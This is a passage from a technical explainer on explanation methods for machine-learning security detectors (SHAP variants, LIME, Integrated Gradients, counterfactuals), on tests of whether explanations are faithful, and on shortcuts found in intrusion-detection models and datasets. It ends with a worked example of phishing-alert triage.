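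The average score with only H and L known is 0.30, so leaving out the young domain lowers the score by 0.60, not by its share of 0.433. The shares add up to 0.80 even if the detector is wrong about the site, so their sum is not evidence that the alert is correct.

### KernelSHAP: an estimate for any detector

Three features have eight possible subsets. The 19 features in Mia and Pritom's phishing table have 524,288, and the number for EMBER2024's 2,568 columns has 774 digits. For most detectors with more than about 20 features, the explanation therefore has to be estimated.

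Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP gets one by regression, as LIME does, but with weights that lead to the Shapley values. A set of s known features out of M has the weight

(M − 1) / (C(M, s) × s × (M − s)),

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are known, which forces the fitted model to match the background average and the item's actual score. In the three-feature example, the other six sets each have a weight of 1/3. If the shares did not have to add up to 0.80, the best fit to those six would be 0.36, 0.06 and 0.16. The requirement raises each share by 0.073, which gives exactly the Shapley values from the table.

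With 19 features, a set with only one known feature or only one unknown feature weighs about 24,000 times as much as a set with nine known features. KernelSHAP therefore weights rows that are almost entirely background as heavily as rows close to the item, whereas LIME gives more weight only to the close ones. Since the program scores a random sample of the sets, two runs on the same alert can give slightly different numbers.

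### TreeSHAP: the exact method for trees

TreeSHAP, described in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018), calculates exact Shapley values for tree ensembles from the structure of the trees, so it needs no sampling. The algorithm follows the item's branch when a tree tests a known feature, but if the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training rows went each way.

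For example, a tree with a single split on Mia and Pritom's young-domain marker scores the 590 shops with a young domain 0.854 and the other 550 0.136. When the domain age is unknown, the score is the average of the two, weighted by the number of shops, which is 0.508. The marker's share for a shop with a young domain is therefore 0.854 − 0.508 = +0.346.

TreeSHAP avoids repeating this walk for every set of features, which would still take far too long, by going through each tree once and tracking what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each leaf. The number of steps grows with T × L × D² instead of T × L × M × 2ᴹ, where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree, D the depth and M the number of features. For 50 balanced trees with 16 leaves each and 19 features, that is roughly 13,000 steps instead of 8 billion. Each feature's share for the whole ensemble is the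 sum of its shares for the individual trees, by the last of Shapley's properties. For neural networks, computing exact Shapley values belongs to a class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm, as *WOODELF-HD* (2026) points out.

### Which comparison: background data or tree paths

TreeSHAP comes in two versions. The one just described uses tree paths, meaning the counts of training rows stored in the trees, and needs no other data. The other combines the item with actual background rows, so its running time grows with the number of those rows. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows and says the software defaults to tree paths if the developer supplies none. The two versions generally give different results when features are correlated, as a young domain and a missing phone number may well be.

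The developer chooses the background data against which an item is compared, and this choice can change the explanation even when the item and the model stay the same. SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function* uses an invented version of the Titanic disaster in which all women and children survive and all men die. The model gives a young boy a survival score of 1.0. When he is compared with all passengers, SHAP assigns +0.385 to being young and −0.145 to being male. When he is compared only with those who died, it assigns the full 1.0 to being young and zero to being male.

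The same can happen with the invented site. Suppose the background contains only young domains, with HTTPS and login forms as common as before. The starting average rises to 0.40, and the remaining 0.50 divides into 0.15 for the missing HTTPS and 0.35 for the login form. The young domain gets zero, although the detector relies on it just as much. This explanation is right for an analyst who wants to know why the detector flagged this new site and not other new sites, but it misleads anyone who believes the comparison is with all sites. An explanation should therefore come with a description of its background data.

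### Which units: log-odds or probability

For XGBoost and LightGBM, SHAP by default explains the sum of the tree outputs, not the score p. This sum is in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so an increase of 1 moves a score of 0.50 to 0.73, but a score of 0.98 only to 0.993.

If the invented site's eight scores came from a single background site, converting each to log-odds would give shares of 2.22 for Y, 0.88 for H and 1.30 for L. They add up to 4.39, the distance from 0.10 to 0.90 in log-odds. The young domain then accounts for 50% of the total instead of 54%, and the missing HTTPS for 20% instead of 17%.

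Here the features rank in the same order in log-odds and in probability, but the order can differ. SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* uses an artificial model in which feature A can add 1 to the log-odds and feature B, in rare cases, can add 100. For a row with neither, B's share is larger in magnitude in log-odds (−6.0, against −0.5 for A), but A's is larger in probability (−0.113, against −0.027 for B). Log-odds suit a developer studying how evidence accumulates, while probability is easier to compare with a score of 0.90. An analyst who sees "+2.22" next to that score with no unit is unlikely to read it correctly.

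SHAP's software can convert a boosted model's shares into probability only when it has background data, so the choice of unit can limit the choice of comparison. This restriction matters less for random forests in scikit-learn, a common programming library, because they already produce probabilities.

### Rows that never existed

Both LIME and SHAP query the detector on artificial rows, which combine some of the item's values with values from elsewhere. Lundberg and Lee's estimate fills in unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones, but in security data they often are not. If the flagged item is a TCP connection and the background row is a UDP connection, a mixed row can have the UDP protocol number and TCP flags, which no real connection has. The detector's training data contains nothing like this row, so its score may be arbitrary, but it still counts towards the explanation.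 TreeSHAP with tree paths does not create such rows because it takes its averages from the trees, while the version with background data mixes rows as KernelSHAP does.

### Integrated Gradients for neural detectors

A developer with access to the inside of a neural network can use its gradients, which measure how much the score changes when a feature changes slightly. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference row r, moves in a straight line to the item x, and adds up the gradients on the way. Feature i receives

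(xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the reference row to 1 at the item. In practice the program takes an average over a number of points along the line. The shares add up to f(x) − f(r), so they too divide a difference between scores.

The choice of reference row matters as much here as the choice of background data does for SHAP. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, applied to an item for which both are 1. Each feature gets half the attribution if the reference is (0, 0), but the second gets all of it if the reference is (1, 0). The points along the line are also artificial. Halfway between a site with a login form (1) and one without (0), the network scores an input with a login-form value of 0.5, which no real site has.

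The method does not work for ordinary decision trees, because their scores jump at thresholds and are flat in between, so the gradient is almost always zero. DeepLIFT, a related method for neural networks, passes differences from a reference input back through the layers. Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues applied both methods, along with LIME and SHAP, to a neural network that sorted real alerts from a university's security operations centre (*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, 2025).

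### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

Some analysts may want to know what change would have kept an item from being flagged. A counterfactual explanation gives them the row x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) to the flagged row x, subject to the score f(x′) being at or below the threshold.

For the invented site, adding HTTPS alone would have prevented the alert. The average of 0.70 with only Y and L known covers both rows without HTTPS, which score 0.90, and rows with it, which must therefore score 0.70 or less. By the same reasoning, an older domain would bring the score to 0.30 or less, and removing the login form would bring it to 0.50 or less. The missing HTTPS has the smallest Shapley value of the three features, so a small share does not mean that a feature made no difference to the verdict.

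The choice of counterfactual depends on how the developer measures distance and which changes count as possible. A site owner can get an HTTPS certificate for free but can't make a domain four years older overnight, so the HTTPS counterfactual is realistic, though it can also help a fraudster avoid detection. A program that changes features without such limits may produce a combination of feature values that no site could have.

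Analysts can also compare an alert with past cases. The program calculates the distance from the flagged row to the rows of earlier cases and displays the nearest ones with their outcomes. If analysts confirmed fraud in four of the five nearest cases, that is evidence about the site as well as context for the score. The cases are real items, so an analyst can open and check them.

However, the detector may treat two sites differently even if a distance formula rates them as similar. Domain age in days will outweigh a yes-or-no feature unless the developer rescales it, and the formula may count features that the detector ignores. One remedy is to compare attributions instead of raw values, so that two sites are close if the detector scored them for similar reasons. Lundberg and colleagues proposed grouping items this way in their 2018 paper.

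### Methods built for security

General methods make assumptions that suit some data better than others, and two groups of security researchers designed replacements. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) presented the first, LEMNA. They objected that LIME treats the detector as linear around the item and the features as independent, and that program code violates both assumptions. LEMNA fits a mixture of several linear models, which together can follow a curved boundary. It also uses the fused lasso, which penalises differences between neighbouring coefficients, so that adjacent bytes tend to receive similar importance. Guo and colleagues reported that LEMNA described the detectors much more accurately than existing methods in tests on malicious PDF files and on finding where functions begin in program code.

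The penalty makes sense for a sequence of bytes but less sense for a table, where column order is arbitrary. Moving "phone number" next to "domain age" could change the explanation even if the detector stayed the same. Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) raised a similar objection for network traffic in *xNIDS*, since the TCP and UDP columns may be adjacent although a packet cannot use both.

Their own method, xNIDS, is for neural intrusion detectors that use earlier packets or connections to help judge the current one. It searches for a small number of past inputs that produce nearly the same score, doubling or halving the number as needed, and then tries to remove inputs from irrelevant hosts and protocols. It makes altered copies of the remaining inputs, giving more weight to recent ones, and fits a model that can drop either a single feature or a whole group, such as all TCP fields. It then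 turns the explanation into blocking rules for firewalls and similar tools. Wei and colleagues tested xNIDS on four detectors and found that it outperformed earlier methods, including LEMNA.

Neither LEMNA nor xNIDS seems to have become standard. In their review, *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) cited evidence that LEMNA may do worse than LIME and SHAP on security tasks, and they did not include it among the nine methods they tested. Kalakoti and colleagues (2025) used only general methods, although their neural network was a type designed for sequences. Researchers are still working on the problem that xNIDS addressed. In *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2026) introduced EXP-SEC, another method for neural intrusion detectors, which aims to match its explanations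 to what analysts already know about attacks.

### The case for a model that needs no explaining

A readable model avoids most of these difficulties. A rule list checks if-then rules in order and applies the first one that matches. For example, it might flag a site if its domain is under 180 days old and it has a login form, then flag any remaining site that asks for a card number without HTTPS, and let the rest pass. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values, so an analyst can see how much a domain age of 41 days contributed. In both cases the explanation is the calculation itself, so it needs no artificial rows and cannot misdescribe the detector. Nadeem and colleagues recommend readable designs partly because the computed explanations they used to debug a network detector sometimes pointed to misleading conclusions.

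The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Bhusal and colleagues make this point about raw data such as system logs, where neural networks often do better. The invented site shows one reason. An additive model that gives each feature only the effect it has alone, in log-odds, would score the site at 0.77, just below the alert threshold of 0.80, because it leaves out the extra risk from a login form on a young domain. A developer could add a term for that pair and keep the model readable, but a detector that depends on hundreds of such combinations would no longer be easy to read.

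The evidence on tabular security data is mixed. In Mia and Pritom's experiments, logistic regression came close to the best model on shops but fell well behind on intrusions. Logistic regression is the most restrictive kind of additive model, with a straight line for each feature, so an additive model with flexible curves might well close part of the gap on intrusions. Mia and Pritom tested neither such a model nor a rule list. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) compared four models on traffic from internet-connected devices. XGBoost performed best overall and a random forest raised the fewest false alarms, but Tolay observes that a compact single tree can remain competitive with larger ensembles.

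A readable model can also mislead an analyst about which features affect the outcome, even if the analyst reads it correctly. Lundberg and colleagues simulated a health outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship less linear, a linear model began to give weight to irrelevant features, while boosted trees were less prone to this.

The accuracy gap between a readable model and a black box is easy to measure on a particular table, so it makes sense to train the readable model first and move to a black box only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the drawbacks of a computed explanation.

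### Choosing a method

| Detector | Explanation needed at once | Several minutes available |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list, linear or additive model | the model's own rules or terms | the same |
| Boosted trees or random forest | TreeSHAP with tree paths | TreeSHAP with chosen background data |
| Neural network with access to its gradients | Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT | KernelSHAP, or a method such as xNIDS for sequences |
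| Any detector that only returns scores | similar past cases | LIME or KernelSHAP |

Counterfactuals can accompany any of these, and are quick to find when only a few features can realistically change.

Times vary a great deal even within a row of the table. In Tolay's tests, TreeSHAP took about 0.3 milliseconds per item for XGBoost but 140 for the random forest. For methods that only query the detector, the time depends mainly on the number of queries. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies to explain one prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. The same 5,000 queries would take almost 17 minutes on a vendor's detector that answered one at a time and took 200 milliseconds for each.

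When a detector is that slow, a developer can train boosted trees to imitate it and run TreeSHAP on the trees. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes this use of tree models. TreeSHAP produces an explanation in milliseconds, but that explanation describes the trees rather than the detector, so it is useful only for alerts on which the two models agree.

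## Checking whether an explanation is right

Developers need a better explanation method if an explanation misdescribes the detector, but a better detector if the explanation correctly describes one that learned the wrong thing. They should first check that the explanation is accurate, since a wrong one can make a sound detector look faulty or hide a real fault.

### Removing the top features

An explanation is faithful if the features it ranks highest are the ones that drive the detector's score. Nobody knows the true ranking for a black box, so researchers usually test faithfulness indirectly, by removing the highest-ranked features and watching the score. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, an early comparison for this field, defined the score that remains after removing the top k features as

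DAₖ = f(x with its k highest-ranked features set to 0).

If the score falls steeply as k grows, the features the explanation ranks highest matter to the score. For the hypothetical site with a young domain (Y), no HTTPS (H) and a login form (L), removing features from highest to lowest Shapley value takes the average score from 0.90 to 0.30, then 0.20 and finally 0.10. The opposite order takes it from 0.90 to 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10. The average height of the curve is 0.33 for the Shapley order and 0.53 for the opposite order, so the Shapley explanation does better.

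Another version of the test removes features one at a time and correlates the drop in the score with each feature's attribution. On the same site, removing Y, H or L alone lowers the score by 0.60, 0.20 and 0.40, while their Shapley values are 0.433, 0.133 and 0.233. The correlation is 0.98. A value near 0 would mean that the attributions were unrelated to the effect of removal. A negative value would mean that removing highly ranked features tends to lower the score less than removing the others.

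Both versions need a value to put in place of a removed feature, and the choice of value can determine the result. Zero works for a yes-or-no feature, but a domain age of zero means the owner registered the domain today, which would probably raise the score. Using the feature's average value avoids this but can produce a combination of values that no real item could have. Redundant features also cause problems. If a detector treats a missing phone number and a free e-mail address as interchangeable warning signs, removing either one alone may change nothing, although the detector uses both.

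Warnecke and colleagues tested six methods on four neural networks: two for Android malware, one for malicious PDF files and one for vulnerable source code. The curve for Integrated Gradients was lowest on average (0.43), followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (0.45), which passes the score back through the network's layers much as DeepLIFT does. LIME averaged 0.58, plain gradients 0.60, LEMNA 0.70 and KernelSHAP 0.82. The two best methods use the network's internals, while LIME, LEMNA and KernelSHAP use only its outputs.

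An explanation can look sensible and still be unfaithful to the model. For example, one code sample copies 100 characters into a space for 50. LIME highlighted the call that does the copying, the actual bug, while Integrated Gradients highlighted an earlier call that LIME counted as evidence against a bug. A programmer would prefer LIME's answer, but the network may well have reacted to the earlier call. The "reliability" score of Kalakoti and colleagues can also favor sensible-looking explanations over faithful ones. It measures the share of five features chosen by a university's analysts that also appear at the top of the explanation, and DeepLIFT did best with 0.68. If the network ignored one of these features, a faithful explanation would lose points for leaving it out.

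### Running the explanation again

LIME and KernelSHAP query the detector on random samples, so a second run on the same item can name different features. Warnecke and colleagues measured repeatability as the share of the top ten features that two runs have in common. LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA all scored below 0.5 on every detector. On the Android detector that reads raw program instructions, where they compared the top 50 features, the overlap was at most 0.04, or about two features in 50. This is probably partly because they gave LIME and LEMNA only 500 altered copies of the program per explanation, for programs with up to 520,000 instructions.

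The three methods that use the network's internals scored 1.0 because they perform the same calculation every time, as does TreeSHAP. Such methods can give the same wrong explanation every time, so a more informative test is to change the item slightly and see whether the explanation changes. Tolay took 100 network flows, slightly changed measures such as packet size and rate, and kept only the altered flows that received the same verdict and nearly the same score. He then compared the top five features before and after using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If four of the five features stay, the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67.

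The average similarity was 0.89 for a random forest, 0.87 for a single decision tree and 0.78 for XGBoost. So for XGBoost, one of the top five features typically changed between two flows that an analyst would consider the same. Some of these changes may be correct, since a small change in a flow can move it across a threshold and onto a different branch of a tree. But an analyst should not give much weight to which feature ranks fifth.

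Some explanations give no feature any weight. KernelSHAP, for example, gave every feature a zero for one harmless Android app. Warnecke and colleagues found that nearly all the altered copies of the app that KernelSHAP used received the same verdict as the original, so its regression had nothing to fit. Only 31% of the benign apps in that dataset had at least 5% of their copies receive the opposite verdict. Empty explanations matter most after a missed attack, when the analyst wants to know why the detector called a malicious file benign.

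### Rows that no network could produce

The faithfulness and repeatability tests both take the detector's answers at face value. Many of those answers concern impossible rows, such as a UDP connection with TCP flags. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, worked out what follows from this. They call a row valid if it obeys four kinds of rule:

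- Values must be possible, so a duration cannot be negative and the protocol must exist.
- Related values must be in the right order, so the longest packet is at least as long as the average one.
- Fields must suit the protocol, so TCP flags are zero outside TCP.
- Calculated fields must be consistent, so the range of packet lengths equals the maximum minus the minimum.

A detector's answers on other rows matter when checking an explanation. In an invented example, two detectors use only the protocol and the SYN flag, which opens a TCP connection.

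| Row | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, SYN flag (the flagged connection) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TCP, no SYN flag | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| UDP, no SYN flag (the background row) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| UDP, SYN flag (impossible) | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Detectors A and B give identical scores on real traffic. Yet with the UDP row as background, SHAP assigns 0.40 to the protocol and 0.20 to the flag for A, but 0 and 0.60 for B. The entire difference comes from how the detectors score an impossible connection, a UDP connection with the flag set. If the program clears the flag in that row before scoring it, SHAP assigns 0.40 to the protocol and 0.20 to the flag for both detectors.

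El-Mahmoud and colleagues proved a general version of this. According to their valid-query theorem, if two detectors give the same answers on all valid rows, an explanation method that queries only valid rows returns the same explanation for both. In the proof, the method starts with the same item and the same random numbers for both detectors, so its first query is the same. Because that row is valid, the answers match, and the method chooses the same second query. This continues until the method computes its explanation from two identical lists of answers. Conversely, if the answer on a single impossible row can change the explanation, then knowing the detector's answers on all valid rows is not enough to determine the explanation.

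"Answers" here means everything the method takes from the model. For Integrated Gradients that includes gradients, which can differ even where scores are equal. For example, f(u, v) = 0 and g(u, v) = v have the same value wherever v = 0, but only g rises if v increases slightly. If only the points with v = 0 are valid, two detectors can have the same score on every valid row and still have different explanations.

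For methods that sample at random, the probability that the two explanations differ is at most the probability of querying at least one impossible row. If that probability differs between the two detectors, the smaller value is the limit. This limit is of little use for ordinary LIME, which may draw thousands of rows per explanation and is then almost certain to include an impossible one. The theorem also applies to the faithfulness test, because replacing a feature with its average can produce an impossible row. The test result then depends on the detector's output for traffic that never occurs.

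The theorem rules out one source of error, which someone who controls the model can also exploit. It does not guarantee a correct explanation, because a program that gave domain age as the explanation for every item, without querying the detector, would still satisfy the theorem.

### What changed when the rows followed the rules

El-Mahmoud and colleagues then built rule-aware versions of several explanation methods. Their version of LIME draws a protocol from the training data, fills in the other categorical features from rows with that protocol, adds noise to the continuous features and repairs any broken rule before scoring the row. Their KernelSHAP repairs its mixed rows in the same way. The changes to the other methods enforce the rules less strictly. TreeSHAP gets a background of benign rows but no repair. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT start from a real training row near the decision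 threshold instead of the row of zeros that the standard versions in this study used.

They compared the standard and rule-aware versions on four intrusion datasets, using a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. The table gives LIME's results, with the standard version first. Repeatability is the Jaccard similarity of the top features across runs, and faithfulness is the correlation between attributions and the fall in the score.

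| | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability, NSL-KDD | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.23 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.62 |
| Repeatability, CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| Repeatability, UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| Repeatability, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 → 0.39 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.60 |
| Faithfulness, NSL-KDD | −0.05 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.66 | 0.14 → 0.38 |
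| Faithfulness, CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.50 → −0.05 | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.21 → 0.29 |
| Faithfulness, UNSW-NB15 | 0.19 → −0.14 | 0.66 → 0.56 | 0.25 → 0.10 |
| Faithfulness, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.49 → −0.30 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.31 → −0.07 |

In six cases, standard LIME named the same top features in every run. With rows that followed the rules, repeatability in those cases fell to an average of 0.575. El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise this result because a developer who saw a perfect score would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. On the other two datasets, repeatability rose in all six cases, from an average of 0.31 to 0.58. The rules therefore removed a large difference in repeatability between datasets, which had more to do with how LIME made up its rows than with the detectors.

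The faithfulness coefficient changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four with the neural network. In four of the five, it went from positive to negative. This does not establish that the rule-aware explanations are worse, because the test replaced features with their averages and so may have used impossible rows itself, and nobody checked how many. A developer can conclude only that how LIME is judged depends on which artificial rows the methods and tests use.

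The experiment also cannot show whether the sampling of rows or the repair caused the changes, because the rule-aware LIME differs from the standard one in both. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not count the impossible rows that the standard methods queried, and they report no uncertainty for individual results. A row can obey every rule and still be unlike any real traffic. No analysts took part, so the study cannot show whether rule-aware explanations lead to better decisions.

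### Agreement between methods

LIME and SHAP often name different features, though agreement between them would seem to support both. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of set-ups on each dataset, each set-up combining a detector with an explanation method. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two set-ups put the features in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The averages were between 0.26 and 0.31. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since many pairs involve different detectors, which may rely on different features. But LIME and SHAP also gave different rankings for the same neural network on NSL-KDD, with a correlation of −0.14.

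Agreement averaged 0.37 among the rule-aware set-ups and 0.22 among the standard ones. It was highest between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, exceeding 0.91 on three datasets. But both methods explained the same network and started from the same kind of reference row, so a badly chosen reference could have distorted both explanations in the same way. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between methods that work differently.

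No explanation method was consistently the most faithful across studies. Integrated Gradients was the most faithful of six methods in Warnecke and colleagues' tests but the least faithful of four in Kalakoti and colleagues' tests, with a correlation of 0.18 against 0.76 for DeepLIFT. SHAP ranked last in Warnecke and colleagues' study, third in Kalakoti and colleagues' and first on the neural network in El-Mahmoud and colleagues'. The studies used different data, reference rows, versions of SHAP and definitions of feature removal, so a developer has to repeat the tests on their own detector.

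Low agreement between explanations is also a reason for caution when explaining a copy of a detector instead of the original. Warnecke and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate two of their detectors, then compared explanations of the copies with explanations of the originals. About seven of the top ten features matched for one Android detector, and between five and six matched for the PDF detector. They considered this better than using LIME or KernelSHAP on the original. Still, three or more of the ten features in such an explanation may apply only to the copy.

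### How long it takes

Repairing rows costs time. El-Mahmoud and colleagues report these averages per explanation, without naming the hardware:

| Detector | Method | Standard (ms) | Rule-aware (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | DeepLIFT | 0.01 | 6.7 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.7 | 54.6 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 65.1 | 828.8 |
| Neural network | LIME | 92.2 | 1,690.6 |
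| Random forest | SHAP | 13.9 | 248.5 |
| Random forest | LIME | 127.3 | 1,738.0 |
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.1 | 1,990.7 |
| XGBoost | LIME | 123.4 | 1,737.4 |

An analyst who opens one alert will hardly notice a two-second wait. But explaining all 10,098 daily alerts in the earlier example with SHAP on XGBoost would take about one second in the standard version and five and a half hours in the rule-aware one, probably because of the number of background rows. A single explanation can also take much longer than two seconds. In Warnecke and colleagues' tests, LEMNA needed about an hour for the largest Android program.

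The time needed to explain a detector's decisions depends on the detector as much as on the explanation method. At the speeds Tolay measured, explaining all 3.1 million flows in his test set would take 120 hours for the random forest, whose trees had up to 20 levels, and 15 minutes for XGBoost, whose trees had up to eight.

Explaining only some of the items can save time. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign flows, explaining only flagged flows halved the work but left every missed attack unexplained. Tolay then also explained unflagged flows with slightly raised scores, which covered about 95% of the missed attacks and still saved between 15% and 23% of the work.

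### A correct explanation of a bad detector

Suppose the explanation passes these tests and names a feature that has nothing to do with attacks. Then the detector has probably learned a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, subtitled "The Emperor has no Clothes", looked for shortcuts in published models for network traffic. Their program, Trustee, extracts a small decision tree that imitates the model:

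1. It replaces the labels in the training data with the model's own verdicts.
2. It trains a tree on a random sample of these rows, typically 30%.
3. It finds rows on which the tree and the model disagree, adds them to the data with the model's verdicts, and trains again. After about 50 rounds it keeps the tree that matches the model best.
4. It cuts away all but the few branches that cover the most rows.
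5. It repeats the whole procedure about ten times and keeps the tree that agrees most with the others.

One of the models was a neural network that uses the first 784 bytes of a recorded connection to classify whether it went through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic and relays it through another server. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee's tree reproduced all of the network's classifications with only three tests, each on a single byte. In the public dataset, the recordings without a VPN begin with an extra header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lack, which shifts the position of everything after it. As a result, byte 49, used in the main test, was the protocol number in most VPN recordings and part of a network card's address in the others. The tree was comparing two unrelated quantities, neither of which gives any information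 about encryption.

Changing the features a detector sees and observing the effect is a stronger test of an explanation than checking whether it matches the detector's verdicts. Jacobs and colleagues doubted that the tree's three tests could capture everything the network did, even though the tree had matched every verdict. They altered those three bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble the other recordings, and the network's performance did not change. The tree had not described what the network depended on, because the network could fall back on other bytes. Its performance dropped to the level of a coin toss only when they scrambled the first 128 bytes, which confirmed the conclusion about the shortcut.

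The second case is a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, one of the datasets in El-Mahmoud and colleagues' study. It recognised every test example of Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back private contents of its memory. The tree identified the attack by the size of the server's largest packet, which is a plausible sign. But when Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. In the recorded attacks, including the only three in the test set, the attacker had never closed the connection between messages. When Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool and similar packet sizes, but closed the connection each time, the forest missed all of them.

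A third model, which used individual bits of packet headers, relied on a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and drops by one at each router. In the dataset, all attacks came from outside the network and all benign traffic from inside, so the counter was closely tied to the label. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.999 on the dataset to 0.282 on traffic from a university campus. The campus labels came from another detector's alerts, so the 0.282 is approximate, but the model recognised none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows.

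Jacobs and colleagues found confirmed or likely problems in all seven models they examined. They could test only models whose code and data were public, and they warn that their cases are not representative.

They also consider local explanations unsuitable for finding such problems. Warnecke and colleagues, however, used local explanations to find suspicious features in all four of their datasets. The PDF detector used the number of US letter-sized pages, and one Android detector treated a request for a touchscreen as a sign of a harmless app. The PDF detector's reliance on JavaScript is harder to judge. The pattern is real, since attackers do use JavaScript and it appeared in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the benign ones, but an attacker who hid the JavaScript might still escape detection.

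### Flaws in the datasets

Shortcuts come from the data, and the public intrusion datasets contain many. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) examined seven popular datasets and, according to the summary in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), found six recurring flaws: too little variety in the features, features that depend heavily on one another, unclear ground truth, traffic that collapses into a few patterns, artificial variety, and wrong labels. These flaws were associated with poor performance on real networks. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) is a case study of errors in CIC-IDS-2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, two of the four datasets on which El-Mahmoud and colleagues based their results.

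Intrusion datasets have problems besides poor labels. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) cites an estimate that public datasets cover only 33% of known attacks. It adds that many datasets have no fixed split between training and test data, and that their makers rarely publish the code for computing features and labels. Without that code, a developer may not be able to find out whether a strange feature reflects the attack or the way the traffic was recorded.

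Tolay audited CICIoT2023, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, and found that 54.8% of its 46.8 million usable rows were exact duplicates, which makes a random split into training and test data especially misleading. In addition, 905 combinations of feature values were labelled benign in some rows and attack in others, so no detector that uses only these features can always classify them correctly.

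XGBoost's most important feature, "Number", had a median of 10 for benign traffic and 100 for attacks. These round values might come from how the dataset's makers grouped packets, though Tolay did not establish this. When he removed the feature and retrained, the F1 score fell by only 0.00002. This shows that the other columns contain enough information to replace "Number", but the original detector may still have relied on it. To test that, he would have had to change the feature without retraining.

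### In what order to check

Cheap checks should come first, and those that diagnose the detector should come after those that diagnose the explanation.

1. Add up the attributions. With SHAP, they should equal the difference between the score and the background average. A mismatch usually points to a software error or the wrong unit. Tolay's first check on XGBoost was invalid because it compared log-odds with probabilities. In the right unit, the largest error was 0.000004.
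2. Time the method and run it again with different random numbers. If the top features change, the sample is too small or the method is unsuitable for the detector. If they stay the same, the explanation may still be wrong.
3. Record the artificial rows and count the impossible ones. If there are many, repair them and compare the two explanations. A large change means that the original explanation depended on answers about items that cannot exist.
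4. Remove the top features, using replacements that keep the row valid, and remove the same number of random features for comparison. If the score falls no further for the top features, the explanation has probably missed what the detector uses, or the detector has redundant features. Removing features in groups helps to tell these apart.
5. Compare the result with a method that works differently but uses the same background data. Disagreement means that an analyst should not rely on the exact ranking.
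6. Look at the leading features across many items, and ask someone who knows the attack and the dataset whether they make sense. A strange feature at this stage suggests a fault in the detector, because the earlier checks have made a fault in the explanation less likely.
7. Change the suspicious feature in realistic items, or collect new attacks that lack it, and run the detector again without retraining. If it now misses attacks that it used to catch, it has learned a shortcut and needs different training data.

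## What analysts do with an alert and what they need explained

Developers can spend days on these checks before a detector goes into use. An analyst has one alert and often only a few minutes, and must decide what to do even if no one has checked the explanation.

### A phishing report

Suppose an employee reports an e-mail that asks staff to log in to the company's online bank. It links to the invented address bank-login-4471.example, and a detector gives the page a score of 0.93. A Tier 1 analyst might handle the report like this:

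1. She reads the alert. The explanation attributes most of the score to a page title that does not match the address and to a password field.
2. She gathers logs and context. According to the mail log, 40 employees received the message. The web log shows that three of them opened the link and one submitted a form.
3. She looks for past cases and finds two from last month with the same wording, both of which turned out to be phishing.
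4. She decides whether to dismiss the alert, escalate it or act. Here she deletes the 40 messages, blocks the address and asks the bank to lock the account of the employee who submitted the form. She also escalates the case, because the attacker may already have used that account.
5. She records what she did and why, so that the next analyst can find the case.

The explanation helped with the first step, but the most important fact for the response, that the form had been submitted, came from the web log. Context can also reverse the verdict. Many companies send staff fake phishing e-mails as training, and such a message could get the same score and the same accurate explanation. The analyst would close that alert because the company sent the message, a fact that isn't in any column of the table.

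### A break-in at a supercomputing centre

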